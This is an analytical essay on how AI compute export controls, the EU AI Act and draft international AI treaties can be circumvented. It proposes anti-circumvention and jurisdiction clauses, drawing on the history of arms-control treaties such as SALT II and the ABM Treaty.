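Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, regulators count data centres together if they are networked to work as a unified whole. A data centre that imports chips for local customers also needs a licence before it switches them to a Chinese developer above the limit. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This may be sensible compliance, but it could also keep each site below the limit.

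Three gaps remain:

- **Unconnected sites.** A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators. If it trains one model across all ten, the sites probably count as linked, but each operator may know only about its own 700.
- **Recommender systems.** The rule exempts commercial systems that choose which products or videos to show people. The same chips can train a language model, so an inspector would need records of the jobs they ran.
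- **Headquarters.** The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. If a company moves and has no Chinese parent, the test no longer covers it, even if the same people run it.

BIS can also withdraw the rule, as it withdrew the Diffusion Rule. A statute would be harder to reverse. The Remote Access Security Act had passed the House of Representatives by 12 November, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026), but is not yet law. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)), but a company that profits from a suspicious customer is unlikely to do so.

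The rules on subsidiaries of listed companies are weaker. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce with China.

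While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS has to list each subsidiary by name. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. Its owners could set up another faster than officials could investigate it. The rule would cover a new subsidiary automatically, but not a sister company, because it extends only from owners to the companies they own. For advanced AI chips, a separate test still applies to every subsidiary whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, whether or not the subsidiary is listed.

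### How the EU reaches foreign developers

Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends mainly on where an AI system has its effects. Article 2 covers providers that place a system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the system's output is used in the EU. For example, if a German employer pays a company in India to rank job applicants with software that runs in India, the Act applies because the employer uses the ranking in Germany.

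It is unclear whether the Act applies when a company did not intend its output to be used in the Union. Article 2 refers to output that "is used" there, but recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there. If a customer in Brazil forwards an Indian company's report to Paris without the company's knowledge, the company could cite the recital to argue that the Act doesn't apply. The rule on outputs also mentions only systems, not general-purpose models.

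This approach works much better than territorial rules against companies that move work abroad to avoid regulation. A company that sells a model in the EU has the same duties under the Act whether it trains the model in Paris or Singapore.

Enforcement against foreign providers is harder. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw the model from the market. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU, but a representative with a small office may have no assets worth seizing. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from online photographs. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total under data protection law, but Clearview had no office in the EU, rejected the regulators'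 authority and did not pay.

Regulators have more power over intermediaries than over developers abroad. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's open models.

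### Do strict rules drive developers abroad?

There is little direct evidence on whether strict AI safety rules push development into other countries, as opponents of regulation often argue. Older industries vary in how readily they move to avoid rules. Nearly half the world's shipping capacity is registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, mostly by owners based elsewhere, because changing a ship's flag takes little more than paperwork. Economists who looked for "pollution havens", countries that attract factories through lax environmental rules, have generally found small effects. A factory needs workers, suppliers and customers, so moving it is expensive.

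A developer can move a training run to another country by renting computers there and sending the data, and the Southeast Asian cases show that companies do this on a large scale. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times count, which found that at least 29 of 85 large data centres in four countries had Chinese customers or part-owners. The count measures commercial ties, not how many of those centres trained models.

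These companies also could not have obtained the best chips at home by changing their conduct, whereas a developer facing a licensing law can apply for a licence. They mostly moved computation. Alibaba and ByteDance kept their headquarters in China. The Irish Times notes that they may not take private data out of the country, so a model customised with a Chinese client's data still has to be trained there.

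California's SB 53 is a weak test of whether companies themselves will leave because of an AI law. It took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. But the law mostly requires documents and reports, which cost far less than moving. A ban on a company's main project would give it a much stronger reason to leave.

Access to a large market gives companies a reason to comply with its rules rather than leave. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes and returned within about a month. But Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. The incentive to comply is weakest for a model that its developer uses only to design other models, because regulators have no product to keep off the market. Strict rules are therefore more likely to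 move training runs abroad than to move whole companies, so a drafter should regulate the company as well as the computers.

### Weak enforcement in the host state

A treaty state can also host forbidden work by not looking for it. Data centres bring a region investment and tax revenue, while the risks from a dangerous model fall mostly on people elsewhere. Local officials may protect a company even if the national government intends to comply. During China's campaign against air pollution after 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and interfered with monitors to protect their industries, so the central government had to send its own inspection teams.

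In the Megaspeed case, much of the pressure to investigate came from outside the host countries. Indonesian police acted on an FBI request. Malaysia said it would check whether chips had been re-exported only after an American senator raised the possibility, according to ServerNews' *Малайзия выяснит, не реэкспортировала ли ИИ-чипы в Китай компания любовницы Хуанга* (2026). This suggests that a host government may not investigate a large investor until someone else asks. It isn't evidence of bad faith, since neither country had promised to enforce American export law.

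The United States uses economic pressure to reach work moved to other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies with an American headquarters or parent. It also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. This works for a government that controls the supply of chips, but treaty parties without that power need a right to inspect each other's data centres.

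### Replacing "on its territory"

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model. Each party must prohibit banned activities on its territory, must not permit them in any place under its control, and must extend its criminal law to its own nationals anywhere. The last duty covers only people, so a drafter of an AI treaty should add companies. The opening words of the sample clause then become:

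> No Party shall **carry out or permit the following in any place under its jurisdiction or control, or permit its nationals or companies to do so anywhere**:
>
> **Annex D**
>
> 1. **Training and deployment take place both where the computers are and where the people directing the work are.**
> 2. **A company belongs to a Party if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, or if that Party's nationals or companies control it through ownership, loans or contracts.**
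> 3. **A developer needs a licence or approval from every Party that must regulate the work.**
> 4. **Data centre operators must find out who ultimately uses their computers. They must report any customer whose rented computers could perform a tenth of the limit in limb (a) within a year. The Parties share these reports.**
> 5. **Each Party inspects its large data centres every year and lets inspectors from other Parties take part, except where Annex C applies.**
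> 6. **If a developer outside the Parties' jurisdiction makes a model that would have needed a licence or approval, nobody may sell it or use it commercially in a Party until the licensing authority finds that it meets the same conditions.**

The words "carry out" also cover a government that trains a model itself. Paragraph 3 prevents a developer from choosing the most lenient licensing authority. It will require several applications for a run spread over several countries, but few runs are large enough to need a licence. The reporting level in paragraph 4 is about 32 H100s, low enough for governments to notice a customer who rents small amounts from many operators.

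The rule on nationals is the most intrusive change. An engineer who emigrated ten years ago would still need permission from their country of origin to join a large training run abroad. Negotiators could limit the rule to people who direct or finance the work, but then a laboratory in a country outside the treaty could recruit the Parties' best engineers.

Paragraph 6 follows the main treaty on pollution from ships, whose parties must not treat ships from non-parties more favourably than their own. The paragraph takes customers away from work done in non-party states but doesn't stop that work. A treaty doesn't bind a state without its consent, so a non-party with its own chips and engineers can still train a model of any size, use it to design a successor and publish the weights. If a non-party has no chip industry, the Parties can slow it down considerably by refusing to supply it, which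 requires a separate ban on transfers. If the United States or China stays outside the treaty, the Parties have much less leverage.

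## Writing a clause against circumvention

Under paragraph 6 of Annex D, nobody in a treaty state may sell an unlicensed foreign model or use it commercially. But a government could send chips and training code to a laboratory in a state outside the treaty and receive a copy of the finished weights for its own ministries. The government would not sell the model or use it commercially, and none of its nationals or companies would have trained it. A drafter could add a paragraph prohibiting this, but there will be other routes that nobody has thought of. Some treaties therefore include an anti-circumvention clause, which forbids defeating the treaty by means that its specific articles do not mention.

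### Five kinds of clause

| Clause | Example | What it adds to the specific articles | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on circumvention | SALT II (1979) | Covers routes that no article mentions | Little on paper, but parties can disagree about almost any case |
| Ban on transfer and deployment abroad | ABM Treaty (1972) | Stops a party from giving limited weapons to an ally or keeping them on its soil | Weapons and technology that the treaty doesn't limit |
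| Ban on conflicting obligations | INF Treaty, START I, New START | Stops a party from promising an ally something that the treaty forbids | Help that a party gives without promising it |
| Ban on assistance | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Chemical Weapons Convention | Covers a party that helps others to do what it may not do itself | Help that falls outside the listed helpers and recipients |
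| Duty against diversion | Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Makes exporters check where weapons will end up | Diversion that happens despite reasonable checks |

SALT II, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, capped each side's long-range missile launchers and bombers. In Article XII, the broadest of these clauses, each party promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner" (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

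The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article IX banned both countries from transferring these systems to other states. Without it, either could have given interceptors to an ally and argued that they no longer counted as its own. An agreed statement extended the ban to blueprints drawn up for building such systems.

A party breaks a ban on conflicting obligations when it signs the conflicting promise, before it has built or delivered anything. Without this earlier breach the ban would be redundant, since a party to the INF Treaty could not lawfully build a banned missile whatever it had promised an ally.

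The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states with nuclear weapons to "assist, encourage, or induce" states without them to make or acquire any. This clause doesn't stop one state without nuclear weapons from helping another, or the United States from helping Britain. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same three verbs but forbids every party to help "anyone", including companies and states outside the treaty. It is the better model for AI, because chips and training methods can come from almost anywhere.

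The Arms Trade Treaty requires an exporting state to assess the risk that weapons will end up with someone other than the buyer, and to take appropriate measures if it detects a diversion. This is a duty to make an effort, so a state that checked a buyer carefully has complied even if the buyer later resells them.

### SALT II and cruise missiles for NATO

The Soviet Union had worried about America's allies since SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze numbers of missile launchers. Britain and France had their own missile submarines, which the agreement did not count. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) recounts that the Soviet Union responded with a unilateral statement claiming the right to match any increase in the allies' modern submarines with more of its own. The United States rejected the claim.

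Soviet negotiators then wanted binding language in SALT II. The November 1975 draft, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, had one article on circumvention and another on transfer. An attached summary proposed deleting both and postponing the issue. In 1977 the Soviet Union was still demanding an explicit ban on transferring technology to third countries. In April 1978 it tentatively offered to accept a general clause instead, and the final treaty contains only the general clause.

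European governments wanted to know whether that clause would stop them from buying American cruise missiles. A protocol to the treaty banned deploying cruise missiles with a range above 600 km on land or at sea until the end of 1981, and the governments feared the ban would become permanent. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979) reports that the Soviet Union was said to regard any transfer of cruise missiles or their technology as circumvention, while the United States insisted it was not. Paul Nitze, an American critic of the treaty, thought the clause appeared to ban significant transfers of the weapons the treaty limited, but found it unclear how far the clause covered components and technology.

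In December 1977 Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told NATO ministers that the United States had made no commitment to withhold the technology. In March 1979 the Council of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, answered a question about the treaty by quoting an American publication that promised "no ban on the transfer of cruise missiles", according to a document published by CVCE, an archive on European history. After the signing in June 1979, the United States formally told NATO that the clause only made explicit a duty that every party to a treaty already has. It said it would decide on transfers case by case, and that a transfer would not automatically be circumvention.

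The drafting history supports both readings. The Americans could say that the negotiators had considered a ban on transfers and dropped it. The Soviets could reply that they had given up the specific ban in exchange for the general one, so the general one must prohibit some transfers. A drafter who wants to stop transfers should ban them in a separate sentence.

Nobody had to decide who was right. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both governments still promised to observe it, but President Reagan abandoned that policy in May 1986. NATO began deploying cruise missiles in Europe in 1983, after the protocol was due to expire. The missiles belonged to the United States, so even a ban on transfers might not have covered them.

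### Exceptions for existing allies

Later American-Soviet treaties dropped the word "circumvent", but the problem of allies remained. When the two countries negotiated the INF Treaty, West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, whose nuclear warheads were under American control. The missiles could fly about 740 km, which was within the range the treaty banned. The Soviet Union wanted them gone, but the United States refused to negotiate about another country's missiles. In August 1987 the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised under pressure to dismantle them once the two superpowers had eliminated theirs. The treaty text doesn't mention the German missiles, which were removed because of Kohl's political promise.

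In START I and New START, the parties agreed not to transfer the long-range weapons those treaties limited, but they exempted "patterns of cooperation" that already existed when they signed. This let the United States keep supplying Trident missiles to Britain, which puts its own warheads on them and carries them in its own submarines. None of these missiles or warheads counted towards the American limits.

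Britain's missiles could add to the forces facing Russia, but supplying them was not circumvention, because Russia had agreed to the exception. Because the exception included a date, the United States could not have started selling Tridents to Japan and called that an existing pattern. But the word "patterns" sets no limit on the number or type of missiles, so if Britain had ordered twice as many, the parties could have disagreed over whether the pattern had changed. A safer exception would name the supply agreement, the recipient and a maximum number of missiles.

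### Nuclear sharing

The United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs at bases in several European countries, including Germany, Italy and Turkey. American personnel guard them in peacetime. Some allies train pilots to drop them, and in a war the American president could release bombs to those crews. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed parties to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". Critics say this arrangement, known as nuclear sharing, prepares for such a transfer.

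The United States answers that no transfer happens while it keeps control of the bombs, and that the treaty no longer applies once a decision has been made to go to war. The first argument fits the text well, although the treaty doesn't define "control". The second is much weaker, because the treaty contains no exception for war, and the rule would do little good if it lapsed just when a transfer became likely.

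The history supports the United States more than the text does. American officials showed this interpretation to the Soviet Union in 1967, and the Soviets did not object. They had already achieved their main goal, the end of a plan for a nuclear fleet owned jointly by NATO members. Between the two superpowers, nuclear sharing therefore looks like an exclusion. But the United States made the interpretation public only in July 1968, days after dozens of countries had signed the treaty, so those countries can fairly say that they never agreed to it.

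Russia later joined the critics, but in 2023 it announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. President Putin defended this by saying the United States had done the same in Europe for decades. If an interpretation benefits one party, its rivals can usually use it too.

An AI treaty could face the same argument about control. A government might keep a model's weights on its own servers and give an ally unlimited use of the model over the internet. The government could truthfully say it had transferred no weights, so a transfer clause should also cover access.

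### Whether a general clause adds anything

Sceptics can quote the American statement of 1979 against general clauses. They can argue that such a clause either repeats the duty parties already have to perform a treaty in good faith, or adds a duty that nobody can define exactly, so an accuser can never prove a breach. SALT II is good evidence for this objection, because the two governments signed the same sentence while reportedly disagreeing about the main thing it was supposed to govern.

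Defenders answer that a general clause is useful mainly because it gives other parties grounds to question a government's conduct, not because it helps them prove circumvention. A government that complies with every specific article could otherwise refuse to discuss what it is doing. Under the clause, other parties can ask why it is, for example, sending training code to a laboratory abroad, and a refusal to answer is itself evidence of circumvention.

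This depends on having somewhere to ask. SALT II gave the job to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that already handled questions under the SALT I agreements and could consider "situations which may be considered ambiguous". According to an account of the commission's early years reproduced by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace archive, whenever the United States raised a question about a Soviet activity, either the activity stopped or further information eased American concern.

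That is encouraging, though the questions concerned compliance with the SALT I agreements, which had no general ban on circumvention. Consultation was less effective later. In 1983 the United States objected to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in a place where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites and did not admit the breach until 1989. SALT II would not have prevented such a delay, because it let each party provide information "on a voluntary basis" and set no deadline.

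So the defenders are right only if the drafter adds a duty to answer, a deadline and a consequence for not answering.

### The wording in AI drafts

The MIRI-linked *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* relies mostly on specific clauses. Its nearest equivalent to Article XII of SALT II is in its first article, which forbids parties to develop superintelligence "by any means". The others resemble the older treaties:

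- **Splitting.** The ban on breaking up clusters also covers reassigning chips "to cause" a cluster to fall below the monitoring threshold. Those words could mean either an aim or a result. If they mean a result, even a laboratory that sells a few chips because it is short of money has broken the rule.
- **Transfer.** The new international agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to states outside the treaty. Equipment for making chips gets no such presumption between parties. The agency would first assess the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty.
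- **Assistance.** No party may assist or encourage banned research, and the draft's examples include funding, hosting, teaching and publishing. This goes further than the three verbs in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it spells out that a lecture can count.
- **Consultation.** A party may raise an "ambiguous" situation as well as a suspected breach. The other must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify within five days. If that fails, the agency's council can help to settle the matter.

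MIRI's researchers also try to block new ways around the limits on training before anyone can use them. Those limits don't stop algorithms from improving, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or endangers verification. This includes research on methods for training a model across scattered computers. Restricting such research would be more effective than waiting for someone to use the results, but it would also restrict scientists who aren't trying to evade the treaty.

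The deadlines are the best part of the draft. Its broad wording is riskier than SALT II's because the draft would let a party, as a last resort, sabotage or attack another state's data centres if it had credible evidence that the state was trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Governments should not be able to base an attack on a disputed reading of "by any means".

### Intent or effect

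A drafter has to decide what counts as circumvention. American export rules forbid acting "with intent to evade" them. Requiring intent protects honest companies, but intent is hard to prove against a government, because governments rarely write down that they mean to evade a treaty and other governments cannot search their files.

A test based on effect avoids this problem. It also suits the danger better, since a model that escapes examination is just as dangerous if its developer had innocent reasons for avoiding it. But it could punish people for results they never sought. The EU's sanctions on Russia take a middle course. They cover people who knowingly take part in activities whose "object or effect" is circumvention, including those who realise this may be the effect and accept the risk.

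For the sample clause, the simplest solution is to use each test for a different question. Effect decides whether a party must put the matter right, and intent decides whether anyone deserves a penalty:

> **No Party shall circumvent this Treaty, through another state or in any other manner, or permit its nationals or companies to do so. No Party shall knowingly assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what this Treaty forbids a Party to do. No Party shall accept international obligations that conflict with this Treaty.**
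>
> **Annex E**
>
> 1. **Conduct circumvents this Treaty if it brings about the same result as work that needs a licence or approval, without one, and no other provision forbids it. Nobody needs to prove intent.**
> 2. **It is not circumvention to stay below a limit by using methods that need less computation, or to use something that the Parties expressly excluded.**
> 3. **If a Party presents evidence of circumvention, the Party concerned must reply within 14 days and support its reply with records. If it does not, or if the records leave the matter open, it must act under paragraph 4.**
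> 4. **The Party must end the conduct or make sure that the work obtains the missing licence or approval. Any further penalty requires proof of intent to evade this Treaty.**
> 5. **No Party shall send advanced AI chips, or give the weights of a model above the limit or access to it, to anyone in a state outside this Treaty, unless that state accepts the Treaty's licensing and inspection rules for them. Before any other export of such chips or weights, a Party must assess the risk of diversion. If it discovers a diversion, it must try to reverse it and tell the other Parties.**

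Paragraph 3 requires evidence first, so that a government can't demand a rival's records just by accusing it. For work under Annex C, the reviewers with security clearance could examine the records instead. The clause has no exception for existing alliances. If a government insists on one, the negotiators should list each agreement by name, with its limits.

**A clear case.** The government from the start of this section sends chips and code to a foreign laboratory. The laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and returns a copy of the weights, as agreed. Paragraph 5 forbids sending the chips, and the ban on assistance covers the code. If the laboratory already had both, and the government only promised in advance to share the finished model's work with it, the general ban would still apply, because the government would have arranged for the model's creation just as if it had commissioned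 the training at home.

Its lawyers might argue that Annex D covers only sale and commercial use, so the drafters meant to leave government use alone. But paragraph 2 protects only what the Parties expressly excluded, and Annex D doesn't mention government use. A student who downloads a model that a foreign laboratory has already published is in a different position, because the student didn't bring the model into being.

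It is unclear whether a company in a treaty state circumvents the treaty by training a model on analogue chips, which multiply numbers by passing electric currents through resistors. Annex A counts integer and floating-point operations, and these chips perform hardly any. If the company can prove that it chose them to save electricity, it would have done nothing wrong under a test of intent.

The test under Annex E is whether the result matches that of a run above the limit. The company estimates that its training was equivalent to 8 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 digital operations, depending on how it adjusts for the chips' lower precision. It calls the chips a better method, which paragraph 2 permits. Another government replies that the chips do the same arithmetic and that Annex A just doesn't count it.

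The second argument is stronger, because paragraph 2 protects people who need less computation, not people whose computation isn't counted. That argument would fail if the negotiators had discussed analogue chips and expressly left them out. Since the estimate ranges from below the limit to above it, the records don't settle whether the computation exceeds the limit, and the company has to apply for a licence. It faces no penalty, and the Parties can add a conversion rate for analogue chips to Annex A. But the company's government might insist that paragraph 2 applies and refuse to act, and the treaty still gives nobody the power to overrule it.

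## Stopping one party from reinterpreting the text

The government that defends its company's analogue chips is arguing about a question the negotiators overlooked. A government can also claim that a treaty never had the meaning everyone gave it. In October 1985, the Reagan administration declared that the ABM Treaty permitted tests that American officials had for thirteen years described as banned.

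The 1972 treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each for defence against long-range missiles, later reduced to one with 100 interceptors. Both governments feared that if either could protect its whole territory, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. In March 1983, President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a nationwide defence, partly using lasers and other weapons in space. The dispute was over whether the United States could build and test such weapons before deciding to deploy them.

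### Three passages

- **Article II** defines an ABM system as a system to counter long-range missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- **Article V** forbids both countries to develop, test or deploy "ABM systems or components" based in space, at sea, in the air or on vehicles.
- **Agreed Statement D** is one of seven statements that the heads of both delegations initialled, published in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). If ABM systems "based on other physical principles" are "created in the future", the parties are to discuss limits on them and agree on those limits by amending the treaty.

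Governments disagreed over whether the ABM Treaty let them develop and test a laser in space, which counters missiles but isn't an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar. The "broad" interpretation, so called because it left governments more freedom, allowed this, while the "narrow" interpretation prohibited it. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, notes that both camps agreed on most other points, including that the treaty forbade deploying such a laser.

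### The broad reading

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the case for the broad reading. It runs as follows:

1. Under Article II, an ABM system must counter long-range missiles and must also consist of the kinds of components that existed in 1972. A space laser meets only the first condition.
2. Article V bans only ABM systems and their components, so it doesn't cover the laser.
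3. Statement D is therefore the only limit on new technology. If Article II covered lasers, the treaty's general ban on deploying ABM systems would already cover them too, and Statement D would be superfluous. Lawyers try not to read a treaty in a way that leaves a provision with no function.
4. Statement D restricts deployment and mentions neither development nor testing. Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in *Weighing the Evidence*, point out that the negotiators named all three activities where they wanted to restrict all three, as in Article V.
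5. Statement D expects governments to "create" such systems, which they can hardly do without developing and testing them.

Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted, in a report summarised in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (McConnell, 1987), that Article V also restricts launchers that reload quickly but has no equivalent limit on lasers, which can fire continuously. This suggests that its drafters were thinking only of missiles.

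Sofaer's best evidence came from the secret negotiating record. The American delegation had proposed banning "other devices" that could do the work of interceptors, launchers or radars, and the Soviet delegation had resisted this. According to the Republican staff report, the Soviets accepted "currently consisting of" only after the Americans assured them that the parties would settle limits on future systems elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* quoted Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation in 1972 and later Reagan's arms control adviser, as saying the Soviets "did not bind themselves to the narrow view". Sofaer's side argued that if the Soviet Union was free to test space lasers, the United States should be too.

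Supporters also cited what officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty. Holmes and Weinrod quote a letter from William Rogers, then secretary of state, which said that the treaty would not permit deployment of a new kind of ABM system but did not mention testing. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, testified that "development work" on new principles was not prohibited.

### The narrow reading

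Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, defended the narrow reading. Nearly all the American negotiators except Nitze did too, including Smith, Raymond Garthoff and the delegation's legal adviser, John Rhinelander.

Sofaer's critics read Article II as defining an ABM system by its function and then listing the components of 1972 as examples. Rhinelander argued that the word "currently" would otherwise be unnecessary. Harbour adds that the comma before "currently" marks the list as extra information, but few governments would rely on a comma for their security. Her much stronger point defeats the first step of Sofaer's argument: Statement D calls the future devices "ABM systems", so the term can't be limited to the components of 1972.

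The claim that Statement D would be superfluous is harder to answer. The reply is that the treaty let both countries develop and test fixed, land-based systems, including lasers, at agreed ranges, and Statement D made clear that they could not deploy such a laser without an agreement. On this view, "created" refers to work on land, which explains why the statement doesn't prohibit testing. Some overlap with the ban on deployment remains, but the negotiators settled the wording of Statement D before they finished that ban, and diplomats often repeat a point to be safe.

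The negotiating record also contains two exchanges that favour the narrow reading. In September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov proposed replacing "other devices" in Article V with a general reference to ABM systems and their components. An American colleague asked whether this covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. In December Garthoff reminded the Soviets that there could be future systems and suggested adding "currently" to the definition. They accepted it the next day and called it a significant concession.

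Sofaer replied that Karpov might have meant better versions of existing missiles and radars. That is possible, but "any type" is an odd way to say it. The record consists of American notes that the Soviets never approved, and Nunn himself acknowledged "some ambiguities" in it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*.

The public evidence was clearer. In 1972 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, was asked whether the treaty would stop the development of lasers to destroy missiles soon after launch. He answered in writing that it banned developing and testing space-based systems but not fixed lasers on land. Senator James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, objected that it would ban a laser in space. The statements by Rogers and Smith fit either reading, since neither mentioned space.

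Both countries also kept to the narrow reading in practice. In June 1985, four months before the Americans changed their position, the chief of the Soviet General Staff wrote in Pravda that the ban on space-based systems covered lasers. Text, testimony and practice together strongly favour the narrow reading, although there is a respectable argument for the broad one based on a single sentence. The narrow reading also suits the treaty's purpose better, because a defence in orbit can't be confined to one site.

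### From television to the Senate

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced the broad reading on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 6 October 1985, saying the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development based on new physical concepts. Five days later Reagan's senior advisers met to review how the government should interpret the treaty. McFarlane wrote in his paper for that meeting, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1985), that the interpretation "came to light" when officials were exploring the treaty's limits on SDI research. They were looking for room to test, which is a good reason for others to check their reading carefully, though it doesn't make the reading wrong.

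The day after the broadcast, Nitze called the legal question ambiguous in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* and warned McFarlane that the broad reading could weaken the American case against the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviets could cite Agreed Statement F, which allowed large radars for tracking objects in space. The American answer depended on reading Statement F in light of the whole treaty. If the Americans read Statement D in isolation, the Soviets could do the same with Statement F.

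European allies objected to the new reading, and the Soviet Union said the American programme would violate the treaty if carried out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. On 14 October Secretary of State George Shultz told an assembly of NATO parliamentarians that the broad reading was "fully justified" but that the point was "moot", because SDI would keep to the restrictive one. His statement calmed the allies but left the administration free to change its practice whenever it chose.

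By early 1987 it was considering doing so. That February, Sofaer's *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* told the White House that the work needed for a final decision was "still incomplete", sixteen months after McFarlane had announced the result. Sofaer also warned that the broad reading might not cover many of the tests the Pentagon wanted, which involved rockets that destroy a missile by hitting it. These tests would be lawful only if the rockets were not "missiles". Another memorandum by Sofaer records that in December 1987 the National Security Council's staff ordered an opinion on this question by mid-January, because the Pentagon needed it to justify a budget request.

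Congress stopped the change. Frye (1986) recounts in *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* that Nunn and other senators had spent months getting the administration to hand over the negotiating record. In March 1987 Nunn published a three-part study in which he rejected Sofaer's account of the negotiations, the Senate's approval and later practice. Sofaer conceded that the review of the Senate's proceedings had been "incomplete". In May he produced a 300-page study in which he still supported the broad reading but called the text ambiguous and said that the Senate had been misled in 1972.

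By then, the Los Angeles Times reported, Nunn's committee had already approved an annual defence bill that would let Congress block tests outside the narrow reading, and Reagan had said he would veto any such bill. Republicans delayed the bill until Nunn vowed to hold up Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*. Late in 1987 Congress passed a compromise that denied money for tests outside the narrow reading but linked the limits to the treaty only implicitly. Congress renewed similar limits in the following years.

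In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on the condition that the United States interpret it according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time, and not adopt a different interpretation without the Senate's consent or a new statute. The Bush administration kept the broad reading of the ABM Treaty as its official position but did not act on it. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the narrow reading was correct.

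### The 1997 demarcation agreements

The Clinton administration also had a problem interpreting the ABM Treaty, which it tried to solve jointly. The treaty limited defences against "strategic" missiles but not against the shorter-range missiles used in regional wars, and it did not define the boundary between the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that one Soviet submarine missile that both sides had treated as strategic in 1972 had a range of only 1,400 km. By the 1990s China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 km. A defence against that missile might therefore count as an ABM system, even if it could do little against a modern Russian missile.

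The United States proposed counting a defence as an ABM system only if someone had shown in a test that it could destroy a target faster than 5 km per second. Russia wanted a limit based on what an interceptor could do, tested or not, and suggested restricting the interceptor's own speed to 3 km per second. It was the same choice between tested and potential performance that the INF negotiators had faced with missile ranges. After almost four years of talks, the parties agreed on this in September 1997:

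| Interceptor for regional defence | Rule | Who judges whether it complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km per second | Lawful if tested only against targets with a speed of at most 5 km per second and a range of at most 3,500 km | Nobody needs to |
| Faster than 3 km per second | The same limits on test targets, but meeting them does not settle whether it is lawful | Each country, for its own systems |
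| Based in space | Banned | Nobody needs to |

The US Army's main new interceptor flew at about 2.8 km per second, slow enough to comply automatically as long as its test targets also stayed within the limits. The Navy's planned interceptors would have flown at 4 km per second or more. The United States could still decide for itself whether they complied, and Russia could only ask for consultations. The agreements were meant to end a dispute over interpretation, but they started a new one over whether both countries had to agree before the United States deployed a fast system. Some Russian observers believed they did, while the Clinton administration insisted that Russia had no veto.

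The agreements never took effect. The Senate had insisted on reviewing them, many Republican senators wanted to abandon the ABM Treaty altogether, and Clinton never submitted the agreements. The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002.

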